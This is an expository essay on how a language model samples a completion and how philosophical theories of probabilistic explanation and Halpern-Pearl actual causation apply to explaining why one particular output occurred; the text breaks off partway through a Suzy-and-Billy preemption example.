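# Explaining why a language model produced one particular sampled output

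## How a language model produces one completion

A large language model is a program that continues text. A user supplies a prompt, such as a question, a set of instructions or some documents, and the model returns a completion, which is the text it generates after that prompt on one occasion. Chatbots, coding assistants and most of the "agents" that carry out tasks on a computer run on such models. The model picks each piece of its output partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many different completions.

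When a particular completion matters, for example because it gave wrong medical advice or deleted a file, people want to know why the model produced it. Answering them requires knowing how the model generated the text and what it means for one event to cause another.

### One step of generation

The model works in tokens, units of text that may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step, the program takes the prefix (the prompt plus the completion so far) and picks the next token.

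The network first turns each token of the prefix into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes the two main operations in each layer. Attention mixes information from earlier positions into the vector at a given position, and a feed-forward operation then transforms each position's vector separately. The numbers computed along the way are the network's activations. After the final layer, the vector at the last position summarizes the whole prefix, typically in 1,000 to 10,000 numbers. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length, fixed since training. To compute a token's score, or logit, the model multiplies that token's vector and the summary vector entry by entry and adds up the products.

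Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example with a toy customer-support agent. The prefix is "refund order please", and the vocabulary has four tokens, each standing for an action.

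| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token and a high temperature spreads it more evenly, but the ranking of tokens stays the same. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and so involves no randomness.

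Temperature alone leaves every token some probability, even tokens that would be absurd in context. If implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Developers therefore usually remove the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales those that remain to sum to one. With $k = 2$ and $T = 1$, the toy agent looks up the order with probability 0.76 and escalates with probability 0.24. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.9$, the agent keeps three of its four options.

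The advantage of top-p is that the number of tokens it keeps varies with the context. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, says that a fixed $k$ can include gibberish when the distribution is sharp and exclude good options when it is flat. The distribution is sharp after "The capital of France is", where nearly all the probability is on one token, and flatter after "The story begins with", where hundreds of tokens might be suitable.

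The surviving tokens can be laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a length equal to its probability. The program generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains it. In the toy case at $T = 1$, without truncation, "look up the order" runs from 0 to 0.637 and "escalate the case" from there to 0.839, so a draw of 0.70 selects "escalate the case". Under top-k with $k = 2$, the first stretch grows to 0.76, so the same draw selects "look up the order". The program appends the chosen token to the prefix and repeats the whole step until it draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

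Aboulalaâ reports that conversational systems normally sample with temperature and top-p as of 2026, and that several leading models now reject custom settings. For example, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k values a user sends. Someone investigating an incident with such a model cannot turn off the randomness and rerun the prompt.

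The probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the tokens of the completion. It follows that nearly every long completion is very improbable. Suppose the leading token has probability 0.45 at each step. Ten leading tokens in a row then have a probability of about one in 2,900, and most other ten-token sequences fare worse. For this reason people rarely ask about the exact wording. They ask about an outcome class, such as all the completions that recommend a certain drug, and the probability of the class is the sum of the probabilities of its members.

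### The computation and the draw

Each step thus has two parts. One process computes a distribution over the vocabulary, and another samples a token from it. Much of this report's later argument depends on separating the two, a distinction Beckers also makes in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*.

The model computes its probabilities by arithmetic, so the same prefix, weights (the numbers set during training) and numerical conditions yield the same probabilities every time. Hydari and Iqbal stress that a standard network does not branch at random while computing the logits. Chance enters when a token is drawn from those probabilities, and the draw usually relies on a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from its starting state. Someone who had recorded that state could in principle replay the run.

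The computation, too, is repeatable only in principle. Commercial servers process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change how the hardware rounds its sums. Hydari and Iqbal, following Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, identify this as a common reason why identical requests get different answers even under greedy decoding. The differences in the logits are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher, and the texts diverge from there.

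Aboulalaâ also points out that the random number carries no information about language. Everything the model has learned and everything the prompt contributes is reflected in the lengths of the stretches on the line. The prompt therefore influences the next token only through the probabilities, and the token is then selected using a number unrelated to the prompt's content.

Many current models generate intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before their final answer. They produce it through the same loop as the answer. As Hydari and Iqbal put it, a reasoning trace is still a token sequence, whether or not the user can see it. Each token in the trace becomes part of the prefix, and all later tokens depend on it, so an early draw can greatly affect the rest of the output. In the customer-support case, a few different tokens turn a command that looks up an order into one that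 escalates a dispute. When two runs reason differently about the same prompt, ordinary sampling over a long text is enough to explain the difference, without assuming that the network chose between hidden paths.

The chain of thought complicates an explanation because it is both part of the completion to be explained and a possible cause of the answer that follows it. Even if it influences the answer, it may not accurately describe the model's computation. For example, a sentence in it can make a particular answer more likely while giving a poor account of why the model generated that sentence.

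A single completion can involve more than a hundred thousand draws. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*, a page on an Anthropic model launched in April 2026, lists a maximum output of 128,000 tokens and a context window (the most text the model can process at once) of a million tokens.

### Causal models and causes on one occasion

Researchers who study causation often write a situation down as a causal model: a set of variables, with an equation for each variable that depends on others in the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill:

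- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the gas connection, the igniter and the presence of meat are each 0 or 1. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and meat on the grill, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done.

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value from outside and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. In the model, this means replacing that variable's equation with the value. If someone forces the flame to 1, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3. A cook who noticed a low flame would suspect the knob or the gas supply, but a cook who had set the flame by other means would have no reason to. Interventions change what a variable affects but not its causes, which makes them a good test of what depends on what.

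Text generation fits this form well. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write each step as three equations, which in slightly simplified form are:

$$D_i = f_D(S_{i-1}), \qquad T_i = f_T(D_i, U_i), \qquad S_i = S_{i-1} \circ T_i$$

The network $f_D$ computes the distribution $D_i$ from the prefix $S_{i-1}$. The sampler $f_T$ then selects the token $T_i$ using $D_i$ and the sampling noise $U_i$, which is a set of random numbers, and $T_i$ is appended to the prefix. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model answers a question about its favourite colour with "blue". One can intervene by replacing "blue" with "purple" and continuing generation with the same network and sampler. One can also change the prompt or overwrite activations inside the network.

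Anyone with full access to a model can delete a paragraph from its prompt and run it again a thousand times. Few other events that people want explained can be rerun with one condition removed. Historians, for example, cannot rerun a famine without the drought.

What those thousand runs establish, though, is in the first instance a general tendency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) contrasts two kinds of claim: "Drowsy driving causes crashes" concerns drowsy driving at large, while "The drought caused the famine" concerns one particular drought and one particular famine. A common way to spell out the general kind is in terms of probability. On the simplest version, $C$ is a cause of $E$ if

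$$P(E \mid C) > P(E \mid \text{not } C)$$

so that smoking causes lung cancer because smokers are more likely to develop it, even though many never do. (Theories of this type need further conditions to rule out mere correlation. A falling barometer also makes a storm more probable, in this sense, without causing it.)

A causal claim can also be about one occasion. *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the claim that Jill's heavy smoking during the 2000s caused her to develop lung cancer. This claim is false unless Jill smoked heavily and developed lung cancer. Those two facts are not enough to make it true, even together with the general truth that smoking causes lung cancer. If Jill had also worked with asbestos for years, the smoking, the asbestos or both might have been responsible. An event that did bring about a particular later event is called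 an actual cause of it. People who ask why a model produced a particular answer on a particular run are asking for the answer's actual causes.

### The two-note example

Suppose a user asks a model to choose between two answers, A and B, and the prompt contains two notes, each recommending B over A. Someone has run the model very many times on each version of the prompt and so knows the following probabilities.

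| Notes in the prompt | Probability of B | Probability of A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| both | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| either one alone | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| neither | 0.20 | 0.80 |

On the occasion in question both notes were present, and the model answered B. Why?

Together, the notes raise the probability of B from 0.20 to 0.90, so "because of the notes" is correct as a statement of tendency. But the model sometimes answers B without any notes, and it answers A one time in ten with both. The table doesn't show whether this particular B would have come up anyway. Running the model more often won't help, because even exact probabilities would not answer that question.

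The notes also duplicate each other. Removing either one lowers the probability of B by only 0.05, but removing both lowers it by 0.70. An investigator who removes one thing at a time would conclude that neither note matters much and miss their combined effect. It is easy to test every combination of two notes, but a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens may repeat the same hint in dozens of places, and each repetition doubles the number of combinations.

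An investigator who looks inside the network has to decide what counts as one internal state before asking which state caused the answer. In the gas grill example, the knob, the flame and the meat were sensible variables to use. A network has thousands of activations for every token at every layer, and none is labelled "the notes favour B". The network may represent that information across many units, each of which may also help represent other things.

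## What is to be explained, and whether a chance outcome can be

The question "Why did the model answer B?" is ambiguous. Someone who asks it may want to know why the model wrote that exact string of tokens, why it wrote something that answers B, why it gave B a probability of 0.90, or why it answered B rather than A. Explaining one of these facts may not explain the others, and philosophers disagree about whether the last one has an explanation.

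### Strings, outcome classes and probabilities

Suppose a model produces a completion of 200 tokens, each of which had a probability of 0.5 when it was drawn. The probability of the whole string is $0.5^{200}$, or about 6 in $10^{61}$. Suppose also that the two possible tokens at every position were wordings that make no difference to the answer, such as "large" and "big". Then there are $2^{200}$ possible strings, all equally improbable, and all of them answer B, so the outcome class has a probability of 1. Real completions are less tidy, but a nearly certain answer commonly comes in a wording that nobody could have predicted.

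Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, draws the same distinction with an example from physics. A nucleus of uranium-238 occasionally emits an alpha particle, which has an energy of 4.18 million electronvolts (MeV) in 77% of cases and 4.13 MeV in the other 23%. To explain why a nucleus decayed, a physicist uses the total chance of decay, the sum of the chances for the two energies. To explain why it emitted a 4.18 MeV particle, the physicist needs the chance for that energy alone. Using the total chance for this second explanation would be a logical mistake, because the general law of decay does not specify the particle's energy. Similarly, a good explanation of why the model answered B fully explains that fact, but it does not explain why the model chose "large" over "big".

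Someone has to decide which strings belong to the class. This is easy when the answer is a letter and harder when it is a paragraph of medical advice. Researchers who resample completions have developed ways to group texts by meaning.

The probability of 0.90 is a different kind of fact, because the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings fix it before any draw. B had a probability of 0.90 rather than 0.20 because the prompt contained the notes, and this explanation would be just as good if the model had said A. Railton similarly argues that an account of a uranium nucleus that leaves out whether it decayed explains only why the decay had a certain probability. Many methods for explaining language models measure how the probability of an output changes when the input changes, so they directly explain that probability.

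### Does an improbable answer have an explanation?

Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), treated an explanation as an argument from laws and particular facts to the conclusion that the event occurred. If the laws have no exceptions, the conclusion follows with certainty. If a law is statistical, the premises can only make the conclusion probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of John Jones, who takes penicillin for a streptococcus infection and recovers. If people who take penicillin are very likely to recover, that law and the fact that Jones took it explain his recovery. If their chance of recovery is below a half, such a law and the same fact don't explain it.

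Hempel's reasoning can be set out in three steps:

1. To explain an event is to show that, given the laws and the circumstances, one should have expected it.
2. If the laws and circumstances give an event a low probability, one should not have expected it.
3. So an event that was improbable in its circumstances has no explanation.

In the two-note example, the prompt explains the actual answer, B, because it gave B a probability of 0.90. If the model had said A, that answer would have had no explanation. The exact wording of almost any long completion would have none either. The rule also gives odd results for strings of tokens. If each of 200 tokens had a probability of 0.98, each would have an explanation, but the whole string would have none because its probability would be only 0.018. Hempel called this nonconjunctiveness and accepted it as inevitable in statistical explanation.

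Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, rejected the first step. A man takes vitamin C for a cold and recovers within a week, as almost everyone who takes vitamin C does. The argument meets Hempel's conditions, but it explains nothing, because colds clear up within a week anyway. Exceptionless laws have the same problem. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, yet the pills don't explain why a particular man avoided pregnancy. Salmon argued that the explanatory facts must be relevant, meaning that they make a difference to the probability of the event. He later wrote that a higher probability is always better for Hempel, but that a high probability has no particular virtue in the relevance model.

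Suppose the prompt in the two-note example also ends with "Thank you", and that these words have no effect on the answer. With both notes in the prompt, the probability of B is 0.90, so an argument that cites "Thank you" along with the notes can meet Hempel's requirement. Salmon's test excludes "Thank you" because the probability is 0.90 with or without it. The two notes together pass his test because they raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.90.

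The test would give a stranger result if the model had said A. The notes lowered the probability of A from 0.80 to 0.10. Salmon first said, roughly, that the explanatory facts should raise the probability of the event, and by that standard the notes don't explain A. But he regarded the increase as a by-product. In his full account a fact can be relevant by lowering the probability, so the notes would belong in the explanation of A. Most people wouldn't say that the model answered A because of two notes recommending B, but they might say that it answered A in spite of them, which is at least informative.

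Richard Jeffrey, whose essay *Statistical Explanation vs. Statistical Inference* Railton quotes, went further and denied that explaining a chance event is a matter of inference. He held that we can understand the random process, and that "the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome". He made an exception for outcomes so probable that people can safely treat them as certain. Railton accepted the general point but dropped the exception. If a truly random wheel of fortune has 99 red stops and one black one, then on Hempel's view we can explain why it stopped on red but not why it stopped on black. Worse, we can't explain why it stopped at one particular red stop, even though it can't land on red without landing on one of them.

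Railton's own account of such an explanation has four parts. Applied to the two-note example, they are:

- a law, derived from an account of the mechanism: this model, with these settings, answers B with probability 0.90 whenever it receives this prompt
- a fact: it received this prompt
- what follows from them: on this occasion B had a probability of 0.90
- an addendum, which does not follow from the rest: and the model did answer B

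If the model had answered A, the explanation would be the same except that the probability would be 0.10 and the addendum would be "and the model did answer A". A reader may feel that the addendum only restates what needed explaining. Railton replies that when an event really was a matter of chance, there is nothing more to find, and that anyone who demands a sufficient reason why one possibility came about and not another is asking for "chances without chance".

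The addendum also lets one explanation lead into the next. Suppose the model writes a chain of thought before it answers. The probability of B is 0.90 before generation begins, but the first hundred tokens happen to favor A, and the probability of B falls to 0.30. The model still answers B. An investigator can explain how those hundred tokens came about, add that they did come about, and use them as the starting point for explaining the answer. Both probabilities are correct, each at its own point in the generation. Hempel, by contrast, had to make the explanation depend on the investigator's knowledge. Someone who had read only the prompt would have an explanation of B, and would lose it on reading the chain of thought.

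Railton's requirement of a mechanism is demanding. He points out that someone can predict bad weather from falling air pressure, and even cite the pressure as a cause, without knowing how it changes the weather. Similarly, someone who has run a model ten thousand times and counted the B's knows the law, but not how the network turns two notes into a probability of 0.90.

Railton's account is also difficult to apply to language models because he intended it only for indeterministic processes. He wrote that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance". A sampler that uses a pseudo-random generator is deterministic, so on a strict reading the true explanation of the answer would include the generator's starting state and leave out the 0.90. Emery (2012), in *Chance, Indeterminacy, and Explanation*, disputes the assumption that chances exist only where the fundamental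 laws are indeterministic. For Emery, chances are the probabilities that explain frequencies. The 0.90 is a chance in this sense because it explains why about nine runs in ten give B. Emery's view better fits the practice of engineers, who have little alternative to treating the draw as chance when they have no record of the generator's state.

Even if improbable outcomes can be explained, their explanations might be worse than those of probable outcomes. Strevens (2000), in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, argues that explanatory practice in statistical physics, past and present, contradicts the idea that the size of a probability makes no difference to how good an explanation is. Physicists usually explain why a gas spreads through a container by showing that the overwhelming majority of the molecules' possible arrangements lead to that result, and the size of the majority seems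 to be part of the explanation. Strevens attributes the opposing view to an impoverished picture of probabilistic processes and to the assumption that all probabilistic explanations have the same form.

If Strevens is right, the explanation of B at 0.90 is better than the explanation of A at 0.10 would have been. Many people would agree, since learning about the notes makes B unsurprising but not A. Railton could answer that B was only easier to predict than A, and that prediction is separate from explanation. The two-note example doesn't settle this, but it shows that the disagreement is about how good an explanation of A would be, since the investigator has the same facts about the process to report either way.

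### B rather than A

Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. He gives up the idea that there is a standard unit of explanation, such as a complete argument from laws. The causes of a car crash may include an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver and a blind corner, each with earlier causes of its own. Nobody could report the whole history, so every explanation is partial, and people who name different causes as "the" cause may just be interested in different parts of it.

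Explanatory information can also be negative. Lewis imagines someone asking why a CIA man was present when a head of state dropped dead, and learning that it was a coincidence, which rules out a plot. An engineer who finds an unexpected A can give the same sort of information by reporting that the prompt contained no hidden instruction, the server had no fault, and the model answers A one time in ten.

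The notes, at least when taken together, are an obvious part of the causal history to mention in explaining the actual answer, B. If the model had answered A, the notes would not be among the causes, because Lewis counts something as a cause of a chance event only if the event would have been much less probable without it, and A would have been more probable without the notes. The causal history of A would include the user's question and whatever in the model's training made it favour A, which has a probability of 0.80 when there are no notes.

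All this concerns the plain question "Why B?" Adding "rather than A" changes what counts as an answer. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025), which builds a mathematical framework on Lewis's thesis, gives the example of someone asking why the American economy is growing at 2%. The answer may be quite different if the person expected 5% than if they are comparing America with countries whose economies are shrinking.

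According to Lewis, a question with "rather than" asks for something in the history of the actual event that would have been absent from the history of the alternative. He visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and good philosophy also helped bring him to Melbourne, but it doesn't answer the question because it would equally have helped bring him to the other cities.

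A chance process offers nothing like the Monash invitation, because everything that led up to the draw would have been the same whichever way it came out. Lewis concludes that nobody can explain why a chance process gave one outcome rather than another, whatever their probabilities. "Why B rather than A?" has no positive answer even though B had a probability of 0.90, and "Why A rather than B?" would have had none if A had come out. He thinks the distinction between explaining an event and explaining why it happened rather than another accounts for two attitudes that seem to conflict. People readily explain chance events, but they also feel that chance essentially involves one thing happening rather than another for no reason. Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, doubts that the distinction removes the conflict, and argues that a chance event with a good explanation may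 still, in a sense, have happened for no reason.

Lewis's argument depends on the two histories being identical up to the outcome. If the sampler used a recorded number, the histories differed in that number. Suppose the answer is a single token, and the sampler picks B for numbers from 0 to 0.90 and A for numbers above 0.90. The number was 0.37, so the model answered B. This correctly answers "Why B rather than A?", but few people who ask that would be satisfied. They want to know how the notes affected the answer, and the notes had no effect on the number.

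Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, argues that Lewis's position is an unstable compromise. Anyone who accepts that undetermined events have explanations should accept that they have contrastive explanations too. Three years earlier Hitchcock, in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims*, had analysed contrast using a relation from probabilistic theories of causation called screening off. One fact screens off another from an outcome if, once the first is given, the second makes no further difference to the outcome's probability. Roughly, someone who asks "Why B rather than A?" takes it for granted that one of the two occurred. A factor $X$ helps to answer the question if it still makes a difference once that is given:

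$$P(B \mid X,\ A \text{ or } B) \neq P(B \mid \text{not } X,\ A \text{ or } B)$$

Suppose the model can also decline to answer, and the prompt includes an instruction that it must choose.

| | B | A | Declines | B, given A or B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| without the instruction | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| with the instruction | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

The instruction doubles the probability of B, so it is a good explanation of why the model answered B rather than declining. But it doesn't explain why the model answered B rather than A. Given that the model answered A or B, the probability of B is the same with or without the instruction (last column), so the fact that it gave one of the two answers screens off the instruction from B.

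In the original example the model always answers A or B, so the condition reduces to comparing 0.90 with 0.20, and the notes explain why it answered B rather than A. If it had answered A, the comparison would be between 0.10 and 0.80. These also differ, so under the bare condition the notes would explain why the model answered A rather than B, which is hard to accept. One could also require the factor to raise the probability of the actual outcome. The notes would then explain the contrast only when the answer is B. That seems more natural, although nothing in the table would then explain why the model answered A rather than B when it did.

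Lewis and Hitchcock agree about the process but disagree about what a "rather than" explanation requires. Lewis looks for a feature that would have been present for one outcome and absent for the other. Hitchcock accepts a feature that makes one outcome more likely relative to the other. An engineer who wants fewer B's has good reason to side with Hitchcock, since removing both notes changes the odds of B against A from 9:1 to 1:4. But A is still possible with the notes present, and nothing about them explains why this run was among the nine in ten that produce B and not the one in ten that produces A. Lewis's argument still holds on that narrower point.

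In practice, many contrastive questions avoid the problem because the alternative is something that happened in another case. Lipton points out that one can ask why Smith rather than Jones contracted a disease, although both could have had it. Similarly, a user may ask why the model output B for her but A for a colleague whose prompt had no notes. The notes are a difference between the histories of the two runs, so even on Lewis's view an explanation can cite them. The random draws may still have made the difference, because the model outputs B one time in five without the notes.

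### What the asker already knows

Lewis lists several ways a true explanation can be unsatisfactory. For example, it may tell the asker something they already know, or concern a part of the history they don't care about. He thinks these faults can occur whenever someone gives information. Others have made the asker's knowledge part of the theory of explanation.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, did so in 2005. They represent what the asker knows by the set of situations that the asker considers possible. Each situation consists of a causal model and the values of all the variables that the model takes as given from outside. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, summarize the definition. A statement explains a fact, for a particular asker, if it meets four conditions:

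1. The fact holds in every situation the asker considers possible.
2. In every such situation where the statement is true, what it describes is an actual cause of the fact.
3. No smaller part of the statement meets the second condition.
4. The statement is false in at least one situation the asker considers possible, so it isn't something the asker already knows.

Someone who has seen the answer B and knows the table of probabilities, but hasn't seen the prompt, would learn something new from "The prompt contained two notes recommending B." For that person, the statement meets the fourth condition. It can't be an explanation for the user who put the notes there, because that user already knows it.

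The second condition is harder to meet when the outcome depends on chance. The asker doesn't know the sampling noise, so the possible situations include every setting of the noise that is compatible with B. Some of those settings must give B both with and without the notes, because 0.90 and 0.20 add up to more than 1. In these situations the notes made no difference to the answer, and it is hard to see how they could have caused it. If they didn't, then on a strict reading "because of the notes" does not explain B to anyone who doesn't know the sampling noise. Almost no everyday explanation of a chance event would meet that standard.

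Harding and colleagues keep the first condition and reject the other three. They start from conversations like one in which Bob sees that Alice is tanned and asks why, and she replies that she was just in Rome. Her reply is a good explanation if Bob can infer that it was sunny there, but a poor one if he knows that it rained all week, or if he already knew about the trip and still wondered about the tan.

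In their model, Alice is tanned if she was in Rome when it was sunny there, if she went to a tanning salon, or both. Given that she is tanned, five combinations of Rome, sun and salon are possible. If she said only "I was in Rome", Bob could rule out two of them, but she might still have had a rainy trip and then gone to the salon. "Because I was in Rome" rules that out too, since Rome would not have caused the tan in that case. It was sunny in both of the remaining combinations, so Bob learns about the weather even though Alice didn't mention it.

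Formally, "because $X$" is true in exactly the situations where $X$ is an actual cause of the fact. A listener who takes the words literally rules out all other situations and rescales the probabilities of the rest. A speaker chooses what to say by anticipating what the listener will conclude. This account is meant to explain many features that earlier definitions had to include as rules, such as people's preference for explanations that tell them something new.

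This helps explain why "because of the notes" may be informative even to the user who wrote the two notes. She already knows what is in the prompt, but the explanation rules out the possibility that the model would have answered B anyway. An assistant that gives her this explanation is therefore making a claim about the notes' effect on this particular run, and whether that claim is true depends on what counts as an actual cause.

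## Definitions of an actual cause

Lawyers often test for a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened anyway. Faulty brakes caused a crash if, but for the fault, there would have been no crash. This relation is called but-for dependence. Most recent definitions of an actual cause are attempts to improve on it, because the test gives wrong answers even in simple cases that involve no chance.

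### Backups and duplicates

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the bottle to shatter, but her throw fails the but-for test because the bottle would have shattered without it. This is a case of preemption, in which one factor produces an outcome that a backup would otherwise have produced.

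In overdetermination, two factors both act, and each is enough to produce the outcome. For example, an arsonist's match and a bolt of lightning both set fire to a dry forest, and either alone would have burned it down. The forest would have burned without the match and also without the lightning, so both fail the test, which seems to leave the fire without a cause. If the forest had been so damp that it would burn only with both, each would have passed.

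In each of these errors, the but-for test misses a cause. In a model without chance, anything that passes the test seems to be a cause. A better definition has to include the missed causes without counting things like Billy's throw as causes.

### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

Halpern and Pearl published a definition in 2001 and updated it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. Under all three versions, one looks for but-for dependence while making some supposition about the other variables. If Billy hadn't thrown, for example, the bottle would have depended on Suzy's throw. That can't be the whole story, since if Suzy hadn't thrown, the bottle would have depended on Billy's. The model also needs variables for the respect in which the two throws differed, which is whose rock hit:

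- Suzy hits = Suzy throws
- Billy hits = Billy throws, and Suzy doesn't hit
- Bottle shatters = Suzy hits, or Billy hits

The 2015 version is the simplest. The fact that $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions, where $X$ can be one variable or several taken together:

- AC1: $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both happened.
- AC2: There is a set $W$ of other variables, with actual values $w^*$, and an alternative value $x'$, such that $\varphi$ would not have happened if $X$ had been $x'$ while $W$ stayed at $w^*$.
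- AC3: $X$ is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

In symbols, AC1 and AC2 are:

$$(M, u) \models (X = x) \wedge \varphi \qquad\qquad (M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w^*]\,\neg\varphi$$

Here $M$ is the causal model, $u$ gives the values of the variables determined outside the model, $\models$ means that what follows is true in that model and setting, and the arrows denote interventions. If $W$ is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 requires that a cause have no unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

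To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we hold "Billy hits" at its actual value, false, and remove her throw. Billy still throws, but by stipulation his rock doesn't hit, so the bottle survives and AC2 holds. Billy's throw fails AC2 because Suzy's rock actually hit the bottle, and there is no variable we could hold at its actual value to make the shattering depend on what Billy did.

It is odd to imagine that Billy throws accurately, nothing is in the way, and his rock still doesn't hit. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, accept that fixing variables in this way seems ad hoc at first, but defend it as a way to isolate one causal path. For example, an applicant's gender might affect a loan decision both through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. To find the effect through salary alone, one holds the perceived reliability at its actual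 value and varies gender. In their summary, $A$ is a cause of $B$ if $A$ is a but-for cause of $B$ conditional on something that was actually true.

The original 2001 definition was more permissive, since it let $W$ take values that it did not actually have. It therefore needed an extra condition to exclude Billy. With $Z$ for the variables outside $W$, including $X$, and $z^*$ for their actual values, its version of AC2 had two parts:

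$$\text{(a)}\;\; [X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi \qquad\qquad \text{(b)}\;\; [X \leftarrow x,\; W \leftarrow w,\; Z' \leftarrow z^*]\,\varphi \;\text{ for every subset } Z' \text{ of } Z$$

Part (b) requires that, under the supposition and with $X$ at its actual value, the outcome still happens even if any of the variables in $Z$ are reset to their actual values. Billy's throw meets part (a), since whether the bottle shatters depends on his throw if Suzy doesn't throw. But if "Billy hits" is reset to its actual value of no, the bottle survives even though Billy throws. His throw therefore fails part (b) and is not a cause.

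Allowing non-actual suppositions caused a problem in the original definition. In an example from Hopkins and Pearl, a prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, but B never fires it, and C kills the prisoner. Under the original definition, A's loading the gun is a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had shot and C hadn't. The 2005 update fixed this by requiring (b) to hold even if one changes only some of the variables in $W$.

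A bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, but the would-be assassin has decided not to poison it. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the antidote is a cause of the man's survival because it would have saved him if the coffee had been poisoned. Under the 2015 definition it isn't, because that definition doesn't allow us to suppose a poisoning that didn't happen. The 2015 definition does imply that the antidote and the absence of poison are together a cause. Halpern finds this not so unreasonable, but allows that intuitions may differ. A prompt instruction that forbids something no user asked for is in the same position as the antidote.

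The versions also disagree about overdetermination. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the match and the lightning are each a cause of the fire, because we can test each one while supposing the other didn't happen. The 2015 definition doesn't allow this, so we have to change both to stop the fire. The cause is therefore the pair, and each member is only part of a cause. Halpern sees it as an advantage of the new definition that it distinguishes a fire that needed both from a fire that needed only one. He also says that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his sense.

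If a prompt repeats a hint thirty times and any one repetition would be enough to produce the output, the cause would be all thirty together. If several repetitions were needed, the case would be more like a vote. When candidate A beats B by 17 votes to 2, any eight of A's voters together are a cause of the victory, because at least eight would have had to switch to B to change the result.

All these verdicts depend on the choice of variables. If the only variables are the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable. Adding variables for whether the match alone, the lightning alone or both burned the forest makes the match and the lightning each a full cause under the 2015 definition. Halpern defends this by arguing that someone who includes such variables must care how the fire came about. He also says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right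 one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

### Why raising the probability is not enough

These definitions require that the outcome would not have happened under some change, which is rarely true when chance is involved. In the two-note example, B has a probability of 0.20 even with neither note in the prompt, so we can't say that removing both notes would have prevented the model from answering B. A definition could instead require only that the outcome would have been less probable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two counterexamples to that, both with Suzy and Billy.

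In the preemption case, Billy's throws hit the bottle 90% of the time and Suzy's hit it 50% of the time. Billy decides to let Suzy go first and to throw only if she doesn't, but there is a 10% chance that he doesn't follow this plan. Suzy throws, Billy doesn't, and Suzy's rock breaks the bottle.

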